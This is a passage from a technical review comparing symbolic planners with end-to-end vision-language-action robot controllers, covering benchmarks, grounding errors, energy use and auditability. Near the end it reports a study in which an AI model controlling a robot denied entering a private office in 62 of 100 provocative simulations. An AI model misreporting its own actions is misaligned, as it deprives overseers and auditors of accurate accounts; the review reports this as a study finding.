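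A developer can respond by adding moved baskets to the tests, and simulation makes this easy. But someone first has to think of moving the basket. The Prolog query for unsafe actions also depended on someone thinking of what to check, but each test covers only a single situation. Häon and colleagues add that a factory can certify a robot for one fixed task, whereas developers expect general-purpose robots to behave well in places nobody has tested.

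*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots after deployment, argues that the ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark is necessary but covers only the AI model under test conditions and does not establish what a particular robot may do at a particular site. It also cites results from ASIMOV-2.0, an earlier version of the benchmark. When models had to consider a robot's physical limits, the laws of physics and camera images together, even the leading models of 2025 violated safety constraints at least 30% of the time. Newer models may well do better, but the result shows that tests can reveal serious problems without access to a model's internals.

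Testing provides good evidence about what a robot will usually do in familiar conditions, but it doesn't explain individual actions and can't establish that something will never happen.

### What European law will require

From 20 January 2027, manufacturers who sell machinery in the European Union will have to follow *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It replaces a 2006 directive and contains special rules for machines "with intended fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy.

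One of these rules is similar to two of the auditor's questions. Where relevant, manufacturers must adapt such a machine to communicate its planned actions, "such as what it is going to do and ...", to operators in a way they can understand. The machine must also respond to people appropriately, for example through words, gestures or movement.

The rule appears among the ergonomic principles, which are meant to reduce discomfort, fatigue and stress for operators. Operators include people who install, clean or repair the machine, but an outside auditor has no right to an explanation under this rule. If current technology does not allow a manufacturer to achieve every objective in the regulation, the manufacturer must come as close as possible.

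Separate rules cover the control system of these machines:

- It must not make the machine act outside its "defined task and movement space".
- It must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
- Where software performs a safety function, the system must be able to record data about its safety-related decisions. The manufacturer has to keep the data for a year, and national authorities can request it to check compliance.

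An auditor can verify the limit on movement space without understanding the VLA. Ordinary software between the network and the motors can reject any command that would take the arm outside a fixed area. The limit on the task is harder to enforce this way, because putting b1 on b2 instead of b2 on b1 may keep the arm in the same area.

It is also unclear which VLAs the special rules cover, because the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". Its introduction mentions machinery that can learn to perform new actions. A robot that keeps learning at work seems to fit this description, but a VLA whose weights stay fixed after it leaves the factory might not, even though its behaviour is just as hard to read. The regulation also exempts some household appliances, which may include certain home robots, and machines built for temporary research use in laboratories.

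For a symbolic robot, a manufacturer could meet the rule on planned actions by displaying the next move and the later move or goal that depends on it. A VLA could display the text it writes before acting. The rule requires the explanation to be comprehensible but does not explicitly require it to be the real cause of the action, so text like DeepThinkVLA's might be enough even if the robot sometimes does something else.

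## Where the readable plan meets the physical world

A robot carries out a checked plan as written only if the initial state in the planning file matches the real table and every motor skill produces the effects in its action description. A plan validator tests neither condition, because it checks the plan only against that file.

In the two-block example, suppose a third block, b3, is standing at (2,2) where the camera can't see it. Because a missing fluent counts as false, the planner treats that position as empty. It returns the usual two moves, the validator accepts them, and the arm pushes b1 into b3. The opposite mistake is safer. If a shadow makes the camera report that b1 isn't clear, the planner finds no plan and the arm stays still.

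Now suppose the camera's readings are all correct, but the gripper opens early and b1 lands two centimetres short of (2,2). Without a new picture, the robot's internal state still changes to at(b1,2,2). The arm then releases b2 over the edge of b1, and b2 falls off. The internal state now contains all six goal fluents, and a log of the run would show two completed moves.

### From pictures to fluents

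Symbol grounding means deciding from sensor data whether a symbolic statement is true in the physical world. PLANTOR's demonstration avoided this problem because the user typed in the coordinates.

One solution is to measure where objects are and compute the fluents from those measurements. Paulius, Agostini and colleagues, in *Bootstrapping Object-Level Planning with Large Language Models*, derive relations such as "on" and "under" from each object's position, orientation and bounding box. They work in simulation and assume that perception supplies exact values for these measurements. A robot with real cameras has to estimate them. The neuro-symbolic system that Duggan and colleagues tested finds the blocks with an object detector, and a second small model estimates their 3D positions from two camera views.

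Another solution is to use a vision-language model. A template turns `(holding bowl)` into "Is the agent holding a bowl?", and the model answers yes or no from the picture. This needs no geometric definition of "holding", so an auditor has no definition to read. *SYMBOLIZER* (2026) avoids separate questions by having the model write out the whole state in a fixed format. The format guarantees that each statement contains the right kinds of objects, but not that the statement is true.

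Merler, Dainese and colleagues (2025), in *ViPlan*, measured how well the question method works. They used the same vision-language models in two roles. As a "grounder", the model only judges fluents, and the symbolic planner Fast Downward chooses the actions. As a "planner", the model looks at the picture and chooses the actions itself. The tasks were stacking coloured blocks and doing simulated household chores, with 25 tasks at each of three levels. These are the average success rates over the five best of 21 open models:

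| Role of the model | Blocks: simple | Medium | Hard | Household: simple | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounder | 67% | 47% | 24% | 11% | 1% | 3% |
| Planner | 22% | 6% | 1% | 58% | 27% | 18% |

The symbolic planner is the same in both domains, so its collapse in the household must come from the fluents it receives. On simple block tasks, GPT-4.1 was right 97% to 100% of the time, depending on the kind of statement. On simple household tasks it did much worse, and the newer GPT-5.2 was no better overall:

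| Statement | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is holding the object | 79% | 86% |
| One object is inside another | 80% | 67% |
| One object is next to another | 52% | 52% |
| One object is on top of another | 83% | 84% |
| The object is open | 50% | 59% |
| The object is within reach | 66% | 49% |

Several of these figures are close to chance. Some of the difficulty comes from definitions, since the simulator has an exact test for "next to" and a model looking at a picture has to guess it. Runs that got stuck may also distort the figures, because the same question is repeated each time a robot retries an action. GPT-5.2 is a year old, and current models may read such scenes better.

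The models that planned directly had another advantage in the household tasks: they could draw on learned patterns of how chores usually go. When Merler and colleagues gave one of them blank images, its success rate on the block tasks fell from 16% to 4%, but its household average stayed at 24%. This is a little worrying for an auditor, because a robot that chooses the right action without using its images will presumably choose the same action in a house where it is wrong.

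### How small errors add up

If each judgement is right with probability *p* and the errors are independent, the chance that *n* judgements are all right is *p*ⁿ.

The two-block plan needs 28 judgements for its two moves. For the initial state, the robot has to decide whether each block is at each of the three positions, on the table, clear, and on top of the other block, which makes 12. Checking the conditions and effects of both moves adds 16, not counting whether the arm is available, which the arm's controller already tracks. A run in ViPlan can take up to 120 judgements.

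| Accuracy per judgement | All 28 right | All 120 right |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 97% | 89% |
| 99% | 75% | 30% |
| 95% | 24% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 5% | less than 0.001% |

To get through 120 judgements without a mistake nine times out of ten, a model could make only about one error in 1,100.

This calculation is too pessimistic in some ways. Not every error matters. In ViPlan's block tasks, for example, the model also judges which columns are left or right of each other, and no action depends on the answer. Errors also cluster, since one badly lit block can make the model misjudge several fluents in the same picture, so more runs have no errors than the calculation predicts. A later check may also correct an earlier mistake.

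Checking an unchanged scene again often doesn't correct a mistake, because Merler and colleagues set the models to give the same answer whenever the question and picture are the same. In one run, an orange block was on top of its column, but the model judged that it wasn't, which made the only useful move illegal and ended the run. In another, the model judged an open window to be closed, so the planner told the robot to open it. An error like this can repeat forever. The simulator rejects an impossible action, but a real arm might break the window.

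### Planning for several possible states

The systems in ViPlan force every judgement into a yes or no. But a vision-language model also assigns a probability to each answer, and a planner can use it. Azran and Keren (2026), in *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception*, give the example of a robot putting away groceries. The model is 60% confident that the top shelf is clear and 95% confident about the bottom one. If the two are independent, there are four possible states:

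- both shelves are clear: 0.60 × 0.95 = 57%
- only the bottom shelf is clear: 0.40 × 0.95 = 38%
- only the top shelf is clear: 0.60 × 0.05 = 3%
- neither is clear: 0.40 × 0.05 = 2%

A planner that plans only for the most likely state may put the milk on the top shelf and knock over a hidden jar. Azran and Keren instead collect the most likely states until their total probability passes a threshold, and look for one plan that works in all of them. With a threshold of 90%, the first two states are enough, and the plan is to use the bottom shelf. The program also uses constraints that Fast Downward extracts from the PDDL file to rule out impossible states, such as an object being in two places at once.

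With GPT-4.1 judging the fluents, planning from the single most likely state reached the goal in 16.7% of 1,200 block problems and 70.7% of 600 grocery problems. Planning for a set of states raised these rates to 32.6% and 80.0%. The system lowers the threshold until it finds a plan. The final threshold is useful to an auditor because it correlated strongly with success in the block problems (r = 0.87).

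Azran, Navat and Keren (2026) applied the same idea to ViPlan's household tasks in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*. They made the tasks harder by removing the information about hidden objects that the original benchmark supplies. In one task, a radio stood behind the gripper, and the model misclassified the robot as already holding the book it had to fetch. Planning for both possibilities avoided the mistake. Compared with yes-or-no grounding, success rose from 40% to 87% on simple tasks, from 21% to 57% on medium ones and from 0% to 67% on hard ones. These percentages could come from as few as 15, 14 and 9 trials, so the size of the gains is uncertain, but the direction is clear.

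These plans are somewhat harder to read because the reason for an action isn't always visible. When a robot opens a cabinet in case the bowl is inside, a reader may need the list of states the planner considered to understand why.

### Making the actions geometrically possible

Even with perfect perception, `move_table_to_table(a1, b1, 1, 1, 2, 2)` doesn't specify how the fingers hold b1, which way b1 faces when it is put down, or how the arm bends on the way. There may be no combination of these that works. Task and motion planning looks for a symbolic plan together with values for these choices that make it physically possible.

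Shen, Garrett and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable GPU-Parallelized Task and Motion Planning*, present a planner called cuTAMP, which works like this:

1. A symbolic search proposes a sequence of actions with blanks for the grasps, placements and joint angles.
2. The program fills in the blanks in up to thousands of different ways. It samples a grasp, for example, and then joint angles that put the hand there.
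3. It adjusts all of these candidates at once on a graphics processor (GPU). Leaving aside preferences such as short paths, it reduces the sum *J*(*x*) = Σ λ꜀ *J*꜀(*x*), where *J*꜀(*x*) measures how badly candidate *x* violates constraint *c* and λ꜀ is the weight of that constraint.
4. If some candidate satisfies every constraint, the program is done. If none does, it goes back and tries a different sequence of actions.

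The problem is hard because the constraints interact. In one test, the robot had to pack five oddly shaped blocks into a tight space, and each candidate consisted of 90 numbers. Random sampling failed in all 50 runs, even with 4,096 candidates at a time. A tuned version of cuTAMP succeeded in all 50 with 1,024 candidates and took 5.4 seconds on average. On an easier problem with a bookshelf, it took 1.5 seconds, while the most reliable version of sampling took 11.6. These times exclude planning the arm's paths, which adds a few hundred milliseconds per movement. *Differentiable Particle Optimization for Fast Sequential Manipulation* (2025) presents a method that optimises placements and paths together, because a placement is useless if the arm can't reach it.

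Geometry can change the symbolic plan too. In another of Shen and colleagues' tests, a robot had to press three buttons. A UR5 arm could reach all of them, but a Franka arm had to pick up a stick first. Using a PDDL file that leaves out reach, a planner would give both robots the same plan, and the Franka's would fail.

PLANTOR omits this step. An engineer could add a motion planner and have Prolog backtrack whenever it rejects a plan, but the search already takes up to 39 seconds, so finding many alternatives would be slow. Permanent facts about which positions each arm can reach would catch the simplest cases with little extra work.

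Task and motion planning also gives an auditor more to check, since a program can test the elbow's whole path before the arm moves. But when cuTAMP finds no solution for a sequence of actions, one may still exist, so it occasionally retries sequences it has rejected. An auditor therefore can't use such a failure to show that the robot will never carry out that sequence.

### Learning the symbols from demonstrations

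So far, a person or a language model has written the action descriptions. A robot can also learn them by watching, which may reduce the mismatch between the file and the world because the descriptions then come from real events.

The neuro-symbolic system in Duggan and colleagues' comparison uses a method that Lorang and colleagues published in 2025. The system learned from 50 demonstrations of picking up a block and placing it somewhere. Each demonstration becomes a transition between two abstract states, and a person labels the transition. The transitions form a graph whose nodes are states and whose edges are skills. The program then merges equivalent states, meaning those from which the same skills lead to equivalent states. An ASP solver infers a PDDL domain from the smaller graph. For each action in that domain, the system trains neural networks to carry out the movement, and each network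 also learns when to stop.

The system was never shown anyone solving the Towers of Hanoi. It learned the rule against putting a larger block on a smaller one from example transitions, which included only permitted moves. The rules it learns therefore depend on the examples. If the demonstrators happen never to put a block in the middle, the graph alone can't show whether that move is forbidden or they just chose not to make it. People also label the transitions and link the states, which is more manual work than the phrase "without manually specified task rules" suggests.

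*One Demo Is All It Takes* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) derives a PDDL domain from a single demonstration and a short task description. Its system, PDDLLM, first invents predicates. It places objects at random in a physics simulator, discards physically impossible arrangements, and divides the rest into regions, such as "directly above, at a height of one block". A language model gives each useful region a name like `is_on`, and the region's boundaries become the test for whether the predicate is true. The system then builds further predicates with "not", "for all" and "there exists".

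Next, PDDLLM translates the demonstration into these predicates. This reduces a recording of over 1,000 time steps to two symbolic states, before and after one block is placed on another, and the language model writes an action that accounts for the change. To guard against bad drafts, the system generates ten domains, drops the ones that fail and has the language model vote on the rest. Over 1,200 tasks, PDDLLM's success rate was at least 20% higher than those of six language-model planners.

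### Do learned symbols mean what they seem to?

In PDDLLM, `is_on` is true when the blocks' relative position falls inside a numerical region. Suppose the blocks are four centimetres wide and the region allows the centre of the upper block to be up to three centimetres off. A block that is more than two centimetres off will topple, so a reader may picture a stable tower from `(is_on b2 b1)` when the test would also accept a falling block. The simulator removes impossible arrangements when the system invents the predicate, but a region that is too coarse can still contain some.

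The auditor can at least read these boundaries and compare them with the size of the blocks. When a vision-language model judges the fluent, there are no boundaries to read, so the auditor has to test the model with borderline pictures. In Lorang and colleagues' method, a person labels the transitions, but the graph contains no words for the conditions that distinguish its states. A solver that has only the graph therefore has no basis for giving those conditions meaningful names.

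Huang and colleagues call their domains "human-interpretable". A high success rate doesn't establish this, because planners ignore what names mean.

Handwritten symbols can also mislead. In Paulius and colleagues' PDDL file, `(on block_1 block_2)` means that block 2 is on top of block 1, the reverse of what most readers would expect. A vocabulary can also be too small to describe what happens. In Azran and Keren's grocery problems, an item can fall on the floor, but the PDDL file allows it to be only on a table or in the gripper, so once an item has fallen, every state the planner can represent is false, however good the camera is.

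*SYMBOLIZER* keeps the symbolic states but replaces the action descriptions with a simulator that predicts what each action will do. Its plans still look readable, but there are no preconditions or effects to explain why a step is there.

### Monitoring the plan as it runs

Since neither perception nor motor skills are fully reliable, many robots recheck the plan as they go. In ViPlan, the vision-language model checks whether the next action's preconditions hold before the robot acts and whether its effects hold afterwards. If a result differs from what the PDDL action implies, the system re-evaluates all the fluents and replans.

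In the two-block example, this would catch the early release. After the first move, the model checks whether b1 is at (2,2) and outputs "no" if it detects the two-centimetre gap. The robot then has to locate b1 and start again from there. Starting again requires the new position to have a name, which it doesn't if the file lists only (1,1), (2,2) and (3,1).

Monitoring also introduces errors. Azran and colleagues point out that a vision-language model can change its answers drastically from one picture to the next, so a robot that replans at every mismatch may spend nearly all its time replanning. Their system keeps a running probability for each fluent and multiplies its odds by the odds from each new picture. If the robot is 90% sure that b1 is at (2,2), the odds are 9 to 1. A picture that gives only 30%, or odds of 3 to 7, lowers them to about 3.9 to 1, or 79%. A second such picture lowers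 the probability to 62% and a third to 41%. One bad picture therefore changes little, but the system counts three pictures with the same glare as three separate pieces of evidence.

The system makes a new plan when the states it planned for become too improbable, when the next action looks unsafe, or when the plan ends without reaching the goal. On hard household tasks it planned 1.9 times per run on average, compared with 10.3 for yes-or-no grounding. Some of that difference comes from starting with a better plan.

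Monitoring gives an auditor evidence of whether the effects in the file occurred this time, which no advance check can provide. Over many runs, the auditor could also use the log to find unreliable action descriptions. But the monitor usually relies on the same camera and model that produced the initial state, so it may repeat the original mistake. It also checks only the fluents in the current action. If the arm nudges b2 while putting down b1, the check before the second move can catch it, but if the arm knocks over a cup that no action mentions, ViPlan's checks won't detect it unless something else goes wrong too. Effect checks also happen after the movement, when the cup may already be broken.

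Monitoring can't make up for a skill that keeps failing, either. Duggan and colleagues' planner-guided VLA could not complete the four-block puzzle even though its instructions were correct.

Replanning also weakens the advance audit. If a person approved the two-move plan and b1 slips, the robot continues with a new plan that nobody has read. Stopping for approval each time is safe but slow. A validator can check the new plan in a fraction of a second, and can also check it against rules such as keeping b2 away from (1,1). An auditor of a robot that replans therefore has to put more effort into those rules and the action descriptions than into any single plan.

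## Measured comparisons of symbolic and end-to-end robots

The most direct comparison of the two designs is the Towers of Hanoi experiment that Duggan and colleagues presented at the robotics conference ICRA in 2026. A simulated Franka arm has to move a tower of blocks from the leftmost of three platforms to the rightmost, one block at a time, without ever putting a larger block on a smaller one. Three blocks take at least seven moves, and four take at least 15.

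### Three systems, one puzzle

The neuro-symbolic system learned its PDDL domain and its motor skills from 50 stacking demonstrations. At run time, the classical planner Metric-FF finds the moves.

Duggan and colleagues used 300 episodes for the two versions of the VLA π0. Half were complete three-block games, and the rest began from other legal arrangements. One version had to work out the moves itself, while the other received a correct plan one step at a time, in wording from its training data. A run ended when the arm went 750 time steps without completing its next step.

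| | Neuro-symbolic system | VLA alone | VLA with correct plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move | 99% | 87% | 59.6% |
| Three blocks | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four blocks | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Training time | 34 minutes | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| Training energy | 0.85 MJ | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ |
| Energy per three-block run | 0.83 kJ | 7.96 kJ | 6.94 kJ |

The paper reports these results as averages over 50 runs. A score of 95% isn't possible with exactly 50 runs, so at least one of the two numbers is approximate, but the differences between the results are far too large for this to matter.

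### How much of the gap is planning?

The first row of the table involves no planning at all, and the VLAs already do worse there. If failures are independent, a single-move success rate of *p* predicts a success rate of *p*ⁿ for a game of *n* moves:

| | Three blocks: predicted | Observed | Four blocks: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuro-symbolic system | 93% | 95% | 86% | 78% |
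| VLA alone | 38% | 34% | 12% | 0% |
| VLA with correct plans | 3% | 0% | 0.04% | 0% |

On three blocks, the single-move results predict all three scores quite well, so weak execution is enough to explain most of the gap between 95% and 34%. A VLA would need to complete about 99.3% of its moves to match the neuro-symbolic system over seven moves.

The failures weren't really independent, though, because many of the VLA's games ended after two completed moves, and most games that got past that point finished. The third move is the first to put one block on top of another, and it also requires the arm to pick up a block from where it has just put it down. Duggan and colleagues write that the failures came mainly from inaccurate movements. The arm often retried a missed grasp but kept failing to reach the right position.

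If execution errors were the only problem, the VLA would have finished about six of 50 games with four blocks. It finished none, and on average it completed less than one of the 30 picks and placements. Both VLAs seemed to repeat the movements of the three-block game, in which the top block goes to the right platform first, although with four blocks it has to go to the middle first.

The plan-guided VLA was explicitly instructed to put the block in the middle but still carried it to the right. It completed this step only when it accidentally dropped the block while passing over the middle platform. An auditor could have read the plan, run it through a validator and found nothing wrong, but the plan did not determine what the arm did.

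Correct plans made the VLA worse even on single moves, which is surprising because breaking a task into steps had helped in earlier work by π0's developers. Duggan and colleagues suggest that the varied commands made the guided version less precise, and that the other version had partly memorised the three-block game.

### Energy

Fine-tuning the VLA took about 80 times as much energy as training the neuro-symbolic system. That fine-tuning used the same amount of energy as 8,600 three-block runs, so training accounts for most of the energy used by a robot that plays only occasionally. These figures exclude the original training of π0. Including it would widen the gap, although that energy is spread across many users.

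At run time, the VLA's computer drew 115 watts and the neuro-symbolic system's drew 19, mainly because only the VLA needs a graphics processor. Duggan and colleagues count that processor's power as zero for the neuro-symbolic system. If it stayed in the machine, its idle power of about 25 watts would raise that system's total to 44. Dividing energy use by the success rate widens the difference, to 23 kilojoules per completed game for the VLA and 0.9 for the neuro-symbolic system.

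The measurements cover only the computers. On a real robot the motors would add to both sides, so the ratio would shrink.

### Objections and replies

The Towers of Hanoi is unusually well suited to symbolic planning because it has exact rules, three positions for the blocks and, with four blocks, only 81 legal arrangements. Duggan and colleagues accept that it is a structured benchmark and limit their conclusion to similar tasks, such as industrial assembly. They also point out that the three-block game was in the VLA's training data, so it should have been an easy test for that model.

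The comparison also covers only one VLA, a 2024 model, and only in simulation. Duggan and colleagues say that better data or settings might improve its success rate, but that most of the difference in energy and training time would probably remain.

A more technical objection is that the official training script for π0 converted target positions into relative movements by default, but the actions in this dataset were already relative. The conversion could have made it harder to learn precise movements, which is where the VLA failed. Duggan and colleagues kept the default to stay consistent with the released model. They say that switching the conversion off did not change the overall pattern, but give no numbers.

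The neuro-symbolic system's object detector gave its motor networks each block's position relative to the gripper, while the VLA had to work this out from the pictures. This advantage has nothing to do with planning. The experiment didn't include a VLA that received the same positions, so it can't separate the benefit of symbols from the benefit of knowing where the blocks are. The single-move result suggests that knowing the positions helps considerably.

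### A real arm in Washington

Kemple's (2025) master's thesis at the University of Washington, *Evaluating Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotic Manipulation*, compared the VLA OpenVLA with a conventional program on a physical WidowX arm. Each tried ten times to put a block on a dot on a sheet of paper. The program located the block with a depth camera and followed a fixed script. It didn't search for a plan, so the experiment compared learned control with programmed control, not with symbolic planning.

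| | Scripted program | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average distance from the dot | 3 mm | 54 mm |
| Average time | 14 s | 64 s |

An error of 54 millimetres is far too large for stacking small blocks, so the success rates make the two look more alike than they are. Kemple used OpenVLA without fine-tuning, and fine-tuning would probably have improved its accuracy.

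The VLA had one advantage, which was that it could recover from a mistake. In one attempt it missed the block, tried again and succeeded. The script checked the table only once, before moving, so it could not have reacted if the gripper had pushed the block aside. The script also needed a full recalibration after anyone bumped the table or the camera. But the VLA did not recover reliably. In its one failure, it repeatedly opened and closed the gripper without grasping the block.

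### Household tasks

The BEHAVIOR Challenge is a competition in which a simulated two-armed robot does whole household chores across several rooms, a less orderly setting than a table with three platforms. The 2026 edition had 100 tasks, including pouring, wiping, spraying and slicing. The organisers invited entries of every kind, including task and motion planning.

End-to-end robots are also tested against symbolic goals. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) explains that each task has a list of conditions in a formal language, and a run succeeds if all of them hold. Otherwise it receives a Q-score, the share of conditions that hold. Only the listed conditions count, so a robot can knock over a vase and still succeed if none of them covers the vase.

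The best entry in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge used a vision-language-action model (VLA) based on π0.5 and completed 12.4% of the hidden test runs, according to the *Challenge Leaderboard*. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), by the entry's developers, calls pretrained VLAs essential but also reports a surprisingly large benefit from a handwritten rule that reopened the gripper after a missed grasp.

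Results improved enormously within a year:

| System | Q-score | Complete success | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 winner: VLA | 0.260 | 12.4% | Hidden, 50 tasks |
| 2026 winner: generated programs and VLAs | 0.683 | 48.2% | Hidden, 100 tasks |
| 2026 second place: learned world-action model | 0.615 | 41.2% | Hidden, 100 tasks |
| A²-MEAS: learned policies only | 0.604 | 40.6% | Public, 100 tasks |
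| A²-MEAS: with reasoning agents | 0.641 | 45.4% | Public, 100 tasks |

*WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the second-place system, a network that predicts future camera images together with the robot's actions and has no symbolic planner. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) presents A²-MEAS, in which a vision-language model monitors for failures and guides the learned policy's next attempt. This raised the rate of complete success by about five percentage points.

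The 2026 winner is closer to the symbolic tradition. NetEase's *踢开具身Scaling的另一扇门* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes how the Huawei team had coding agents use existing perception, planning and control tools to write a program for a task. The agents ran the program, studied the logs and videos, and rewrote whatever had failed. People could correct the agents as they worked. For each task, the finished system chooses either one of these programs or a VLA.

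An auditor can read such a program before the robot moves, but it isn't a symbolic plan, because the robot chooses between branches based on what its cameras detect during the run. The program may also lack stated effects for a validator to check.

None of these results shows how a PDDL planner would perform on the same 100 tasks. It would depend on judging fluents correctly from camera images, which was already the weak point in ViPlan's much simpler household scenes.

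### What still goes wrong

*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to the 2025 winner that came ninth. The VLA alone reached a Q-score of 0.392. The team compared the causes of failure on ten tasks in both years. Failures from actions in the wrong order fell from 13 episodes to about 7, partly because the team had removed the ends of demonstrations, where the operator kept moving after completing the task. Failures from clumsiness, mostly inaccurate picking and placing that a better plan wouldn't have prevented, stayed at around 30 episodes.

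One of the remaining order errors resembles the four-block result from Tufts. When packing books into a box, the robot sometimes reached for the books before it had put the box in place. It did this even though a separate part of the model tracks which stage the task has reached, and Larchenko and colleagues confirmed that its signal was correct.

The VLA could also depend heavily on familiar positions. Its Q-score for cooking bacon fell from 0.757 in 2025 to zero. In seven of the ten test runs, the tray was on a lower refrigerator shelf, about 41 centimetres below its height in every demonstration. The lower shelf can't fully explain the drop, because the other three runs failed too.

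VLAs can be trained to move accurately. In Larchenko (2026), *Off-Policy RL with Online Inference Tuning*, a VLA improved by reinforcement learning succeeded in 99.3% of runs on RoboEval, another simulated benchmark, with 1,000 new starting conditions for each task. At that rate, seven consecutive moves would succeed 95% of the time, the same as the neuro-symbolic system's score on three blocks. The 87% success rate per move in the Tufts study is therefore weak evidence of what VLAs can achieve with more training, although RoboEval's tasks are different and this result doesn't show that the VLA could play Towers of Hanoi.

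In real-robot tests on 12 tabletop tasks in five household settings, the policy in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* succeeded 58% of the time, compared with 27% for π0.5. The tasks included storage, food preparation and tool use.

Cloth is probably the clearest case for learned control. A towel can crumple in countless ways, and no short list of fluents is enough to predict what pulling one corner will do. None of these studies compares a symbolic planner with a VLA on cloth, but learned policies can fold it. Larchenko and colleagues mention a folding policy, built on their 2025 VLA, that came first in the online round of the 2026 LeHome Challenge and second in the offline round. A symbolic planner could still include a `fold_towel` action and leave the movement to a policy like this one.

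### General-purpose models as robot controllers

Some of the strongest results of 2026 come from systems in which a general-purpose model controls the robot by writing short programs, a design that is neither symbolic nor end-to-end. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) notes that OpenAI's Astra has beaten leading VLAs at manipulation.

Larchenko and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 14 of the BEHAVIOR tasks that their VLA was bad at. After practising on training scenes and writing notes for later use, it reached an average Q-score of 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the VLA. But a typical run took 38 minutes, about 17 times longer than real time, and cost tens of dollars. The simulation also paused while the model was processing, which wouldn't happen in a real kitchen.

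The same approach also competes with traditional planners. In *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems* (2026), coding agents wrote one program for each type of problem. With GPT-6 Astra, these programs beat a task and motion planner in 15 of the 16 environments where one was available. The agents worked without the hand-designed models and skills that the planners relied on.

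Such programs can be quite easy to inspect. The robot agent in *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) has no ready-made command for grasping, so its code locates the object, moves the gripper above it, descends in a straight line and closes the fingers while checking the gap between them. Each command returns what it measured or reached, so a program can check every step.

General-purpose models can also work in unfamiliar surroundings. In *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), Astra directed a humanoid robot in a kitchen it had not seen before. The robot threw away cartons and fetched medicine that was out of view. Astra called skills such as walking, picking and opening drawers directly, without an intermediate vision-language-action (VLA) model or extra training.

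Such a model's statements about its own actions are less reliable evidence than its code. Bhamidipaty and colleagues ran 100 simulations in which Claude Fable 5.1 controlled a robot near a private office. In 62 of them, it denied having entered the office although it knew or suspected that it had. They designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so this isn't a normal rate, but an auditor should check the robot's logs as well as its explanation.

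### Reaction time

Larchenko and colleagues' VLA takes 0.12 seconds to produce a chunk of actions, and the robot carries out about 0.43 seconds of that chunk before looking again. If somebody moves a cup just after the robot has looked, the robot will start to respond about half a second later. A²-MEAS can carry out 32 actions between looks, which takes about a second at the simulator's 30 steps per second. Kemple's robot was much slower, making about one small movement every two seconds.

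A symbolic planner does most of its computing before the robot moves and searches again each time the robot replans. If one search takes *T* seconds and the robot replans *r* times, the total computing time is (1 + *r*)*T*. A VLA that needs *c* seconds to compute each chunk of actions and produces a new chunk every *d* seconds uses (*L*/*d*)*c* seconds of computing during a task lasting *L* seconds. With Larchenko and colleagues' figures, a two-minute task requires about 32 seconds of computing. PLANTOR's 20-block search took 39 seconds, so the totals are similar if the robot doesn't have to replan.

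The VLA spreads its computation over the whole task, whereas PLANTOR's robot would stand still for 39 seconds at the start and again after every unexpected event. On ViPlan's hard household tasks, Azran and colleagues' baseline planned about ten times per run, which at PLANTOR's speed would mean almost seven minutes of waiting.

PLANTOR is an unusually slow example, and the Towers of Hanoi is so small that almost any planner can solve it instantly. Planning with a language model can be slower than either. In Duggan and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 took an average of 63 seconds to plan a game from two pictures, and 16% of its plans were invalid.

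Many unexpected changes don't require a new plan. The motor networks in the neuro-symbolic system use the block's position relative to the gripper, so in principle they can follow a block that has shifted slightly. The system has to replan only when a fluent changes, for instance when somebody puts another block on the target. In the Tufts study, the neuro-symbolic system also moved faster, taking 6.3 seconds per move compared with 13.8 for the VLA alone.

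### Planners that direct a VLA

One compromise is to have a symbolic planner choose the steps and a VLA carry them out. The plan-guided VLA from Tufts worked this way and completed no games, but other versions have done better.

*Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation* (Chavan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task graph in which every step has conditions that a camera can check. The graph determines which steps are allowed next, and π0.5 performs them. In a test with a real arm sorting instruments, the system drew a ring in the camera image to mark where each instrument should go. The arm completed all 25 test steps with the ring and 20 without it. In all five failures, the arm put the instrument in the wrong container.

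This is weaker evidence that the VLA follows instructions than it might seem, because without the ring, the instruction referred only to the "highlighted" container and nothing was highlighted. In the two steps where the container was ambiguous, the robot chose correctly in 5 of 10 attempts, the rate expected from guessing. Another version, which learned during training where to direct its attention, received "left" or "right" in words and also completed all 25 steps. Chavan and colleagues have not yet tested the whole system, including the graph's choice of steps.

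*NS-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) turns the instruction into a list of basic actions and uses a pointer to track the current one. This raised success on a real robot from 40% to 60%. On LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, the gain after training on a few demonstrations was smaller, from 71.2% to 76.5%. The pointer only moves forward, so it can't return to the step that placed a block if the block later falls.

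Some hybrids use a planner for the movements that are easy to calculate. *Make Your VLA More Robust Without More Data By Interleaving Motion Planning* (2026) alternates between a motion planner and a VLA on BEHAVIOR tasks. The Q-score rose from 0 to 0.56 for collecting toys and from 0.23 to 0.70 for bringing water, but stayed at 0 for canning meat. In RoboHarness, another hybrid described by He and colleagues, GPT-5.5 switches between π0.5 and a task and motion planner. It succeeded in 43% of 60 runs on six selected tasks.

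Connecting the steps is a separate problem. He et al. cite Rui et al., who found that a VLA can complete one skill but leave the robot in a state where the next skill fails. For example, the robot may be holding a cup at an angle that prevents it from putting the cup down. In the PDDL file, `holding(cup)` is still true, so the next action is legal. An engineer can add a fluent for the angle once somebody has noticed the problem.

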